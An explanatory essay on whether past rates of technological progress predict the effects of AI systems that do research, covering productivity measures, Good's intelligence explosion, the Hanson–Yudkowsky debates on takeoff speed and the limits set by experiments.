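# Do historical rates of technological progress predict the effects of AI systems that conduct research?

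## What the question asks and how progress is measured

Technological progress depends on research, and people have long built things that make research easier. Writing and printing preserved and spread results, microscopes and telescopes let scientists observe more, and computers took over calculation. Some AI systems now carry out parts of research themselves. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether past rates of progress predict the effects of such systems.

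Income per person in the United States has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine and the internet. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) writes that a desktop computer now holds about 100 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. This raises the question of whether AI that does research would change the growth rate, when so large an improvement in the main instrument of modern research did not. In slides for a talk on the essay, Jones compares two scenarios, one in which AI speeds growth up dramatically and one in which it turns out to be "business as usual". To choose between them, we need to specify what counts as doing research and which kind of progress we mean.

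### Research tools and automated researchers

A research tool is an invention that helps people do research but leaves them to direct it. A compound microscope, for example, shows a biologist things too small to see with the naked eye, but the biologist still picks the specimen, decides what to look for and interprets the image. Computers have mostly served research in the same way. Jones observes that they invert matrices very quickly, while people decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

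An automated researcher is an AI system that does research itself. An early and fairly clear case is Adam, a robot scientist that Ross King and his colleagues built in the 2000s to study yeast genes. Adam stored background knowledge and competing hypotheses as logical statements. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots, interpreted the data and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that Adam was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles. Adam worked in a very narrow field that people had chosen for it.

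King separates the two categories by whether a system completes the whole research loop, from existing knowledge to a question, a hypothesis, an experiment and back to revised knowledge. He counts a system that misses any step as a tool, however important its scientific contribution. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has supplied structures for more than 200 million proteins and has surely done more for biology than Adam did. King still classes it as a predictor because people gave it the problem, the input format, the training data and the measure of success.

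Software that lays out computer chips is a borderline case of an AI system that conducts research. Engineers give the program a circuit and a set of goals, such as short wires and a small area, and the program works out where a huge number of components should go. No person directs each placement, and the finished layout may be one that no engineer would have drawn. But the engineers chose the circuit and the goals, and they judge the result. King grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5, and layout software fits his level 1, where a system performs one bounded task such as "optimising a specified function". At level 3 a system selects and runs its own experiments within a question that people have set, and at level 5 it finds important problems for itself. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) describes a shorter scale of "tool", "analyst" and "scientist". Layout software could plausibly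 be a tool, which does well-defined tasks under direct supervision, or an analyst, which does analysis within boundaries that people set.

The chip case matters because the chips go on to run later versions of the software. A machine thus contributes to its own successor, though people are involved at every step. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) treated such programs as ordinary, listing computer-aided design among the tools that free people from "low-level drudgery". He contrasted them with a machine far more intelligent than humans, which he thought would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

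Autonomy therefore comes in degrees, and a laboratory can hand over one part of research while keeping the rest. Autonomy also differs from ability. King points out that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or mistaken work.

### Measures of progress

The broadest measure is world output, the value of all goods and services produced in a year, adjusted for inflation. It rises with population even if nobody invents anything, so economists interested in technology usually divide it by population or use total factor productivity instead.

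Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Statisticians calculate it by dividing an index of output by an index of the two inputs combined, which excludes growth from extra workers and machines. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), the output of private businesses outside farming rose 2.6% in 2025 and their combined inputs rose 1.7%, so total factor productivity rose 0.8% after rounding. Output per hour of work, the more familiar "labour productivity", rose 2.2%, nearly three times as much, because it also includes the effects of more capital per hour and changes in the composition of the workforce.

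Economists usually use total factor productivity as a proxy for technology, but it is a remainder, so it also includes whatever else the calculation leaves out. The notes to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* data series list efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources alongside technological change. If workers move from badly run firms to well-run ones, total factor productivity rises even if no one discovers anything new.

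Engineers tend to measure progress in a single technology by its doubling time. In the best-known case, Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Another measure is price. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) reports that a $349 graphics card delivered 0.3 teraflops (trillion calculations per second) in 2007, and a $299 card delivered 15.1 in 2024. These figures imply that the price of a teraflop fell from $1,163 to $20, halving about every three years.

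Even within one technology, whether progress appears to have slowed can depend on how it is measured. Baily and colleagues recount that until 2003, chipmakers shrank the features on a leading chip enough to halve the area they occupied every two years. The shrinking then slowed markedly. The number of transistors per chip kept climbing, partly because manufacturers made the chips larger, so a count of transistors may not show the slowdown.

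Another approach is to count discoveries, such as theorems, solved problems and new drugs. This is the most direct measure of research, and it doesn't require waiting for the economy to use the results. But it is hard to decide how much weight each discovery should get. AlphaFold has produced 200 million structures, but nobody would conclude that medicine has advanced in proportion. Counting papers is worse, since King warns that a system can automate the production of research reports without producing much insight. A count based on a list of open problems drawn up in advance is harder to inflate, but the easier problems will probably be solved first, making early progress look too fast.

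These measures can diverge widely, partly because national output weights each product by what people spend on it. Jones shows in his slides that information technology has stayed at a few percent of value added in the United States since the 1980s, even though computers are everywhere, because their prices fell so quickly. If an industry makes up 4% of the economy and its productivity rises by 25% in a year, the productivity of the whole economy rises by only about 1%.

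An invention raises output when people use it, which may be long after it is made. Jones notes that electricity and computers changed the economy over about 50 years. Some benefits hardly show up in output. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post on the published version of Jones's essay, raises the possibility that AI-based research could give people now alive several decades more of healthy life. The post counts this separately from economic growth and suggests that it could matter more. A forecast that AI will "speed up progress" therefore needs to name a measure, because AI could multiply the number of mathematical problems solved each year while total factor productivity barely rose.

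### Level, growth rate and acceleration

Whichever measure of progress one uses, an invention can raise the level once, permanently raise the growth rate, or make the growth rate keep rising.

Three inventions could have different effects on an economy that has an output of 100 and would otherwise grow 2% a year. The first adds an extra 10% to output during the first year and nothing afterwards. The second permanently raises growth to 4% a year. The third leaves growth at 2% in the first year but adds a percentage point every year after that, so the economy grows 3% in the second year, 4% in the third and so on.

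| Year | No invention | One-time rise in level | Lasting rise in growth rate | Growth rate that keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 102 | 112 | 104 | 102 |
| 3 | 106 | 117 | 112 | 109 |
| 5 | 110 | 121 | 122 | 122 |
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 148 | 187 |
| 20 | 149 | 163 | 219 | 859 |

After one year, the one-time rise appears to have had by far the largest effect, and the acceleration appears to have had none. After five years, the three inventions have produced almost the same output. An observer could distinguish them by growth during the fifth year (2%, 4% and 6%), but not by the total gain since the start. By year 20, the accelerating economy is more than five times the size of the one with the one-time rise. A short run of good results from AI is similarly hard to interpret, since it may be the start of a faster trend or a single step up to a new level.

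Baily and colleagues give historical examples of the milder cases. The light bulb raised productivity as workplaces adopted it, because people could see better and had fewer accidents, but the extra growth stopped once every workplace had one. The electric dynamo's effect lasted longer. It first replaced the belts and shafts that carried power around a factory, then allowed firms to rearrange the factory itself, which produced a series of overlapping boosts like the light bulb's. The microscope is what economists call an invention of a method of invention. Baily and colleagues argue that such inventions produce a sustained increase in productivity growth by making research cheaper. They group generative AI, the kind that produces text, code and images, with both the dynamo and the microscope. A newer version of the work, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily,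 Byrne and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same division between fading and long-lasting effects.

Growth that keeps accelerating is the more speculative case. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers describes an extreme version, which he calls a speed explosion and traces to the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that AI systems of human ability design computer processors and need two years of their own working time to double processing speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run on the new processors at twice the speed, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by the end of which speed would have passed every finite value. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics would stop the process well before then. The last column of the table shows a much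 less extreme case, in which the growth rate also rises without limit but output stays finite at every date.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea that AI might cause this kind of acceleration goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.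 Later writers often drop this proviso, though Vinge quotes it in full. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He expected such machines to design all the later ones and declined to guess what principles they would use.

Chalmers spells out the step that Good left implicit. If people can build a machine that is more intelligent than they are and better at designing machines, then that machine can design something more intelligent than anything people could have designed. People designed the first machine, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The next machine can do the same.

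The inference implies that each machine would be better than the last, but not by how much. If one generation improved on its predecessor by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, the series would still level off about a fifth above its starting point. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats it as an open quantitative question whether reinvested intelligence brings steady or diminishing returns. It also distinguishes the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems, from a general speedup of the economy. For example, the economist Robin Hanson has modelled a world in which computers run copies of human brains and economic output doubles within months, though no mind in it is smarter than a person. Conceivably, AI capability could also climb steeply while output lags behind.

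Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers call a short takeoff fast and a long one slow. In growth models, a singularity is a curve that would reach infinity at a finite date, as in the speed explosion. In older essays, such as Vinge's, it is a change so great that nobody can foresee what comes after it.

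## The argument that earlier inventions only amplified human minds

I. J. Good expected that machines able to design machines would start runaway improvement. People have used inventions to make further inventions at least since they learned to write, yet growth in the United States has stayed slow and steady. One reply is that writing, printing and computers helped human brains without changing them, while an automated researcher could improve the hardware and software it thinks with.

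### Premises and conclusions

Yudkowsky gave this reply its fullest form in 2013. It has three premises:

1. Human brains of nearly constant speed, size and design have produced all the technological progress in recorded history.
2. Inventions raised what those brains could produce, but nobody could use the gains to give researchers faster, larger or better-designed brains.
3. An automated researcher runs on computers and software, which research can improve, so its discoveries can make it a better researcher.

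Yudkowsky allows that people may have evolved somewhat over the past 10,000 years, but he considers any such changes tiny compared with a redesign of the brain. The second premise is that people can't use the proceeds of an invention to buy bigger or faster brains. A chipmaker can spend its profits on more engineers and better computers for them, but it can't hire an engineer with a brain three times the usual size or speed up its engineers' neurons. The developer of an automated researcher could do something like both by enlarging the system or moving it to faster chips. The developer could also rewrite the system's algorithms, and the system could do much of that work itself.

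The premises support the weak conclusion that the modest effect of past research tools is poor evidence about automated researchers. In every past case a human brain directed the research at its usual speed, so the record can't show what happens without that limit. This conclusion doesn't favour fast progress, because automated researchers could also matter less than people hope.

The strong conclusion, that progress will explode, needs more than the three premises. The difficulty of further improvements must not rise so quickly that it cancels each gain in the researcher's ability. Thinking must be the main limit on research, rather than experiments, factories or money. The generation time must also be short. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI system rewrites its own code and rents extra computing power, because waiting for new chip factories would add years to each generation. An explosion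 in world output would require still more. Hanson (1998) argued in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that a technology could cause one early only if it greatly raised the rate of return on investment.

### From natural selection to Moore's law

Vinge reached the strong conclusion in 1993 by comparing human thought with natural selection. In the central passage, which Hanson (1998) quotes in *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*, he wrote that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each solution in the real world, while people can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that run such simulations much faster still to differ from humans as radically as humans differ from other animals.

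This comparison suits the argument better than the history of tools does, because the problem-solver itself changed when humans arose. But it is a single case, and it gives little idea of how fast machines would be. Almost anything that can plan will outpace natural selection, which has no foresight and needs many generations to spread a useful change, but a machine has to outpace human researchers, who can already plan. Vinge was more cautious when he restated the point in 1998, calling a near-vertical rise a "plausible side effect" of superintelligence.

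Yudkowsky used a calculation instead of an analogy. His 1996 web essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, starts from the fact that computer performance had doubled every couple of years under the direction of "constant, unenhanced minds". It then supposes that the researchers run on the computers they design, which leads to the speed explosion that Chalmers describes, with the same two-year doublings. In 2013 Yudkowsky repeated the calculation with an initial doubling time of 18 months. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the total is 18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... = 36 months, by which time computing speed would be infinite.

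The 36-month sum assumes that researchers stay on their old computers until each doubling is complete. Suppose instead that they upgrade continuously. Let *s* be the speed of computers, starting at 1, and *t* the calendar time in months. Human researchers who double *s* every 18 months increase it by (ln 2 / 18) × *s* per month. Researchers who run at speed *s* do *s* months of work in each calendar month, so the rate becomes (ln 2 / 18) × *s*². The solution is *s* = 1 / (1 − *t* ln 2 / 18), which goes to infinity when *t* reaches 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months. Yudkowsky gives an equation of this kind alongside the sum.

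The table gives the number of months that researchers would take to reach each speed.

| Computer speed (start = 1) | Human researchers | Automated, upgraded at each doubling | Automated, upgraded continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 36 | 27 | 19.5 |
| 8 | 54 | 31.5 | 22.7 |
| 16 | 72 | 33.8 | 24.3 |
| 1,024 | 180 | 36.0 | 25.9 |

Both automated columns assume that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each doubling took twice as much thought as the one before, researchers whose speed also doubled each time would still need 18 months per doubling, and Moore's law would continue unchanged. If each took 1.5 times as much, the intervals would shrink by a quarter each time and add up to 72 months. If each took three times as much, the intervals would lengthen to 27 months and then 40.5, so progress would slow even though the researchers kept getting faster.

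The whole result therefore depends on how quickly chip design gets harder. Yudkowsky posted a short version of the calculation in November 1996 to Extropians, an email list for people interested in future technology. Hanson replied in the list's digest that a more detailed argument was needed to show that computer power doubles every two years of the researchers' own time. He also pointed out that computer power is not the same as smartness.

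### The exchange of September 1998

Two years later, Hanson tried to start a more careful discussion. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and an open debate followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

On 7 September Hanson paraphrased Vinge as claiming that rates of progress rise with the speed of the processors involved, whether brains or computers. He tested this claim against growth in world output. Growth accelerated greatly over the previous hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, though brains ran at the same speed throughout. Computer processors became vastly faster during the twentieth century, without much increase in growth.

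Growth accelerated while human brains stayed the same, which is strong evidence that it doesn't depend on processor speed alone. Something else must have raised it, such as larger populations or accumulated knowledge. A fixed brain therefore doesn't imply a fixed growth rate, though faster researchers might still make a difference.

Yudkowsky responded to the evidence from computers the next day, writing that "computer processors aren't intelligent, so their increase in speed doesn't make a difference." This is the weak conclusion, and it is reasonable, since those processors only did calculations for human researchers. He also claimed that progress is "obviously" proportional to processor speed, all else being equal, provided that either problem-solving is the main bottleneck or the machines that handle physical materials work as fast as the minds do.

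In a parallel thread, *Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson disputed the premise that people can't improve their own minds. He argued that humans had been doing so for a long time, mostly through social organisation, and that scores had risen greatly even on tests designed to measure individual intelligence. He concluded from this history that people try the easiest big improvements first, which offsets their growing ability to improve. He also concluded that most growth comes from many small advances, and that a whole economy improves together rather than one creature improving itself. He asked why an isolated AI system should find a long stream of easy, large improvements when nothing comparable ever had.

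Yudkowsky answered that evolution had designed human brains, whereas a self-improving AI system would design itself. He expected such a system to either stall or leap ahead, depending on whether each gain in intelligence was enough to produce the next. He also claimed that writing and printing had each produced "sharp decreases in time-scale", which is in tension with the idea that we can learn little about AI from such tools.

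Hanson replied on 10 September that Yudkowsky was now accepting analogies with human history after all. In Hanson's reading, that history contained sudden rises in growth rates but no sudden jumps in level. The Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe, may have been a breakthrough, but their numbers did not multiply a hundredfold in a few years. He added that a culture is already as "self-enhancing" as anyone could wish, because it can change what adults teach the young.

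Hanson's point about culture means the second premise needs narrowing. Schooling changes how people think, and societies put some of the proceeds of invention into better schooling. But they can't use those proceeds to change neuron speed, brain size or the basic way the brain learns. The weak conclusion therefore holds only if these fixed features matter a great deal compared with what culture can alter. The exchange did not settle whether they do. By 17 September Yudkowsky had given up historical comparisons entirely, writing that the analogies in favour of a singularity were as worthless as those against it.

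On 18 September, in a post titled *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Hanson called the calculation in *Staring into the Singularity* the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He wasn't sure whether the doubling time was meant to depend on all the thinking done by humanity and its computers, or only on the thinking that goes into computer hardware, but neither version fitted the facts as he understood them. World population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in doubling times. The number of hardware researchers had also grown over half a century without a proportionate fall. He was giving his impression, and he asked whether anyone had figures.

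Adding researchers is different from speeding up existing ones, because one engineer often has to wait for another's result. But if it takes more and more people to keep up the same pace, each doubling probably does require more work than the last, which the calculation leaves out.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had intended the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He added that the human progress curve would no longer apply once AI systems could affect the speed of progress. He still regarded the scenario as a minimum, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. Hanson objected that a scenario that is too optimistic about some things isn't a lower bound just because it is pessimistic about others, and he asked for a technical analysis of timing. Yudkowsky refused to supply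 equations like those of economic forecasters, saying that such equations had never predicted the course of the human race. He said he had enough confidence in his rough models and would not dress them up in "impressive mathematical uniforms".

Another member of the list, Damien Sullivan, replied to Hanson's post by denying that chip designers had ever been "unenhanced" (Sullivan 1998). He pointed out that engineers were already using each chip to design a faster one. He doubted that anyone could build the chips of 1998 within two years without using their predecessors, and thought that a processor like the Pentium Pro might be too complicated for an unaided person to design at all. He argued that even paper was a mental enhancement, since it lets people store ideas outside their heads. He expected the next step to continue this series of enhancements, and saw no reason why it would be "explosive,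 as opposed to exponential".

If Sullivan is right, the 18-month doubling time already includes some feedback from computers to their own design, and that feedback has produced only steady growth. Ten years later, Yudkowsky took up the point in *Sustained Strong Recursion* and considered what would happen if the chipmaker Intel gave its engineers much older or much newer computers. He guessed that the doubling time would change from 18 months to 19 or 17, because computing power was not what limited the engineers. He admitted that he didn't work at Intel and couldn't really know.

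These two views are more compatible than they look. Engineers may be unable to design a modern chip without computers, yet gain little from computers that are ten times faster, because they still have to do the rest of the work themselves. Sullivan's example would then show that a tool can be indispensable without speeding up the work much, which supports the weak conclusion. It doesn't support the strong conclusion, because an automated researcher might speed up design and then run into some other limit.

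Hanson and Yudkowsky continued their argument after the official two weeks, in a thread called *AI big wins*. Yudkowsky proposed that self-improvement must be either flat or sharp. On 24 September Hanson replied that economists had studied many equations for growth, and that growth need not explode "just because a previously fixed factor is allowed to grow". Even an equation that reaches infinity could take centuries to produce substantial growth, depending on its constants. Yudkowsky then disowned the Moore's law argument as "fundamentally worthless", but stood by the idea behind it. In his view, intelligence was "not a factor" in the equation but "the equation itself".

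Hanson wasn't satisfied with that slogan and pointed out that many systems have feedback without explosive growth. He wanted an argument about rates of change rather than eventual consequences. In a second post that day, he wrote that growth is slower than exponential if the function that turns intelligence into improvements is concave, meaning that each extra unit of intelligence adds less than the one before.

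Suppose a system with an intelligence of 100, on some scale, improves itself in rounds. If each round adds the square root of its current intelligence, it gains 10 points, then about 10.5, then about 11, so its growth rate falls from 10% to 9.5% and then 9.1%. If each round instead adds one-thousandth of the square of its current intelligence, it gains 10 points, then 12.1, then about 14.9, so its growth rate rises from 10% to 11% and then 12.2%. In both cases the system uses its intelligence to increase its intelligence, and after one round an observer couldn't tell which case it was.

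On 27 September Hanson gave a reason to expect the slowing case. A smarter AI system would carry out each improvement more quickly, but it would already have made the easiest and most promising ones. Yudkowsky welcomed this as "the kind of argument I wanted to hear", and Hanson answered that he had made the same argument in his first comment on Vinge. A day later Hanson wrote that the two seemed to be "going in circles".

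### The outside view and the Lucas critique

By 2013 Yudkowsky saw the disagreement as one about method. Hanson used the outside view, which forecasts from what happened in similar past cases. This method has good experimental support. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining this year's trips in detail. Planners who know a project from the inside also tend to be more optimistic and less accurate than experienced outsiders.

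Yudkowsky countered this with a warning from the economist Robert Lucas. While the US Federal Reserve was trying to hold inflation down, economists observed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. When the Federal Reserve then allowed more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that economists should predict the effect of a new policy by modelling the preferences and constraints behind people's behaviour. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to Moore's law. Engineers with human brains produced the trend, so forecasters should model how engineers improve chips before assuming that the trend would continue with a different kind of engineer.

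Yudkowsky put a version of this argument to the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil in 2001. Kurzweil had drawn a graph on which Moore's law continued past the point where a $1,000 computer would match a human brain, and on to a billion times that power. Yudkowsky asked why minds so much more powerful would improve computers only at the human rate. Kurzweil answered that machine superintelligence was what would keep the trend going, and suggested that the work might get harder as fast as the machines got better at it. Yudkowsky stresses that this was an impromptu answer, and that Kurzweil seems to have changed his position since.

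Kurzweil's suggestion corresponds to the case in which each doubling takes twice as much thought as the last. Yudkowsky objects that if difficulty had always risen like that, human engineers, who think at a constant speed, could never have sustained exponential progress, and that it would be a strange coincidence if chips became harder to design just as AI took over. But the number of engineers grew, which weakens the objection. Yudkowsky himself reports that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into successive generations of chips, which could have sustained progress despite a steep rise in difficulty.

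He also reports that computing power doubled faster than the investment did. If extra speed helps as much as extra staff, each doubling took less than twice as much work as the last, and progress by automated researchers would still accelerate. For example, if investment doubled every 36 months and computing power every 18, each doubling would take about 1.4 times as much work as the last, and the recursive calculation would reach infinity after about 61 months instead of 36. However, part of the investment went into factories, which faster thinking might not speed up at all.

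Yudkowsky's best example of a causal model predicting better than extrapolation comes from physics. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in steps. After each of the early steps, the level of neutrons rose and then settled. Before the final step, Fermi announced that this time the level would keep climbing, and it did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. Someone who had seen only the earlier readings would have expected another plateau. Fermi predicted the climb because he understood *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to, and knew that it was about to pass 1. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium.

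### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky uses *k* as a metaphor for the return on intelligence that a system reinvests in itself. In one of his three scenarios, the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Each step takes exponentially more computing than the last, so self-improvement soon peters out. Engineers might build a machine as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it achieves much less than he did, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

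In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy, which reinvests its output and grows roughly exponentially. AI takes over a growing share of the work, and the growth rate rises gradually. Yudkowsky loosely attributes this view to Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. Growth would still become much faster, since Hanson had predicted that the world economy would come to double in between a month and a year, compared with about 15 years at the time.

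In the "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and gains quickly feed back into further improvement. The speed of that feedback matters as much as the size of *k*. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its reaction rate took two minutes to double because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the neutrons that emerge immediately had been enough to give the same *k*, the rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI system that improves by editing its own code resembles this faster pile, while one that has to wait for new chips resembles Fermi's.

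People often cite computer chess in support of the fizzle. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes more than 30 years in which computing power and algorithms improved exponentially while the ratings of chess programs rose only linearly. But the shape of this curve depends on the rating scale. In chess's Elo system, a player 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. A linear rise in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Yudkowsky adds that better software can replace a lot of hardware. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700, and a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power.

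Yudkowsky supports the prediction of an intelligence explosion with evidence from the evolution of the human brain. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements to the brain do not seem to have become drastically harder. This evidence bears directly on brain design, which stayed fixed throughout the history of technology. But Yudkowsky calls his summary "incredibly oversimplified", and the steps that are hard for an engineer may differ from those that were hard for natural selection.

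### Reference classes and untested theories

Yudkowsky mainly objects to the outside view because everyone who uses it picks a different reference class. Kurzweil chose the history of Moore's law. Hanson chose earlier jumps in economic growth, such as the arrival of farming and industry. A commenter on an online forum put the singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world", which have a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky sees no way to settle such a dispute, since each person can insist on their own class. He thinks the method works for Christmas shopping because one Christmas is much like another, and that it should work less well for an event that differs from past cases more than they differ from one another. He also finds Hanson's estimate of the next doubling time far too precise for the evidence.

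Hanson had defended his approach in 2008, in a long online debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book. He argued that new mechanisms and abstractions are very easy to invent, and that there are countless ways to divide up the world. People can find out which are useful by trying them on familiar matters, where there is plenty of data to expose a bad one. Superhuman AI is unfamiliar, so a mistaken concept can go unnoticed, and forecasters should rely on ideas that have already proved themselves elsewhere. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. He also expected that people would argue that their own case was an exception, as investors had when they claimed that the old rules didn't apply to internet companies.

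The 1998 debate provides some support for Hanson here. Yudkowsky listed five "big wins" in the history of AI, among them neural networks and Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules. Hanson replied that Lenat himself now believed in collecting huge numbers of small pieces of knowledge, as he was doing in his Cyc project. Of all these approaches, only neural networks led to the leading AI systems of 2026, and they also needed enormous amounts of data and computing power. Both men's theories of how AI would advance were plausible then, but nobody could yet test them.

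However, caution about new concepts can also distort forecasts. Hanson's model of an economy of copied human brains lets the number of minds grow, but leaves out larger or better-designed ones. Yudkowsky argues that this biases its predictions downwards, because no number of chimpanzees can match the intellectual output of one human. Hanson responded that he had never claimed the missing factors were negligible, and that any usable model has to neglect something important. That is a fair defence of the model, but it doesn't estimate the effects of the missing factors, and a forecaster who leaves out better-designed minds for lack of data in effect assumes that they add nothing.

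Yudkowsky admits that causal models have a similar weakness to reference classes. People also disagree about which causes are obvious, and a complicated model is hard to fit to limited data. He claims that a disagreement about causes at least gives the two sides something to check. He proposes that each side write down a formal curve for the returns on reinvested intelligence and state which past observations would refute it. For example, a curve for chip design would have to reproduce both the steady doubling of computing power and the rising effort behind it. Testing a curve against the chip industry would also meet much of Hanson's demand, since the industry is a familiar case with a long record.

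## What changes when the researchers think faster than humans

To explain why the trend in chip progress might not continue once machines design the chips, Yudkowsky imagined engineers who think a million times faster than people. Other writers have reversed the comparison and asked how much a laboratory would lose if its researchers slowed down. These thought experiments don't provide measurements, but they can reveal a forecast's unstated assumptions. Estimating a rate of progress also requires knowing how much of research is thinking.

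### Minds a million times faster

Neurons fire between about 2 and 200 times per second and pass signals along at 1 to 100 metres per second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation in the brain also gives off about a million times as much heat as physics requires at room temperature. Yudkowsky concludes that a machine could think at least a million times faster than a brain without quantum computing or similarly exotic hardware. It would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and about 2,400 years' worth, roughly the time between Socrates and Alan Turing, in about 21 hours.

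He disputed the assumption behind Kurzweil's graph, that Moore's law would keep to its schedule no matter who designed the chips. On that schedule, engineers who think a million times faster than humans would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of computers, which they would experience as 1.5 million years. Hardly anyone would predict that, so the schedule must depend on how fast the engineers think.

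The example doesn't show how much sooner the next chips would arrive. Yudkowsky applies the million-fold figure only to "internal" thinking, which doesn't have to wait for the outside world, and chipmakers also have to build factories. If a factory took a year to build, the fast engineers might shorten a chip generation only from 18 months to 12. The million-fold figure is also based on the physics of computation, not on any AI system. Yudkowsky allows that the first advanced AI might think slowly, because it might already need a large share of the world's computing power.

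### Speed, number and quality

Serial speed is how many steps a mind can complete in a given time when each step depends on the one before. It matters because many discoveries have to come in order. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone else had discovered electricity and published the result.

Suppose a field needs ten discoveries, each of which takes a team one year of thought. If the discoveries are independent, ten teams can make them all in a year, and so can one team that thinks ten times faster. If each discovery depends on the one before, the fast team still needs only one year, but ten ordinary teams need ten years because they can't work on the discoveries at the same time. More people can therefore substitute for faster thinking only when the work can be divided. This limits an argument by Max More, a philosopher who commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, that a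 community of humans could match a fast mind by dividing up the work.

Yudkowsky thinks science gains much more from extra time than from extra people. One of his examples is Intel, which spent only about 17% of its sales on research but had not hired twice as many researchers to bring out chips twice as fast. He infers that the company expected its best discoveries to build on earlier ones. But Intel may have judged that the extra chips would not repay the cost, or, as a reader of his draft suggested, it may have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

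He also doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. Several explanations fit this impression, and they have different implications for AI. If discoveries mostly have to come in order, faster minds would help a great deal. If problems have become harder, faster minds would face the same difficulty. If universities and funding agencies waste the extra scientists, a well-organised group of AI systems might avoid that waste even without being fast.

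Thinking faster doesn't easily make up for a lower quality of mind. Vinge pointed out that a dog that thinks very fast still can't play chess. Numbers don't easily make up for quality either. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a team of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by majority vote. The team played far better than its strongest members could have individually, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky first took this as evidence that human brains combine poorly, then added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the evidence.

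AI could change all three at once. A developer can run many copies of a system, and whatever one copy learns can in principle pass to the rest, whereas every human chess player has to learn the game separately. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems match top human researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's current computing power could run the equivalent of millions of them. Such companies employ thousands of people. However, better hardware may increase the number of copies more than their speed, because single processors have become only a little faster at working through a sequence of steps since 2004.

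### Waiting for experiments

More's main objection was that a superfast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. He expected a surge in progress, but no sudden break with the past.

Yudkowsky accepts that access to equipment limits research in some fields. Physicists who study high-energy particles have to wait for accelerators, and many astronomers depend on expensive space telescopes. He writes that doubling the speed of every astronomer would leave them "twice as frustrated about telescope time". Theoretical mathematicians, by contrast, need almost no equipment.

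Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to predict how much speeding up one part of a program speeds up the whole. The law also applies to research projects. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*) times faster.

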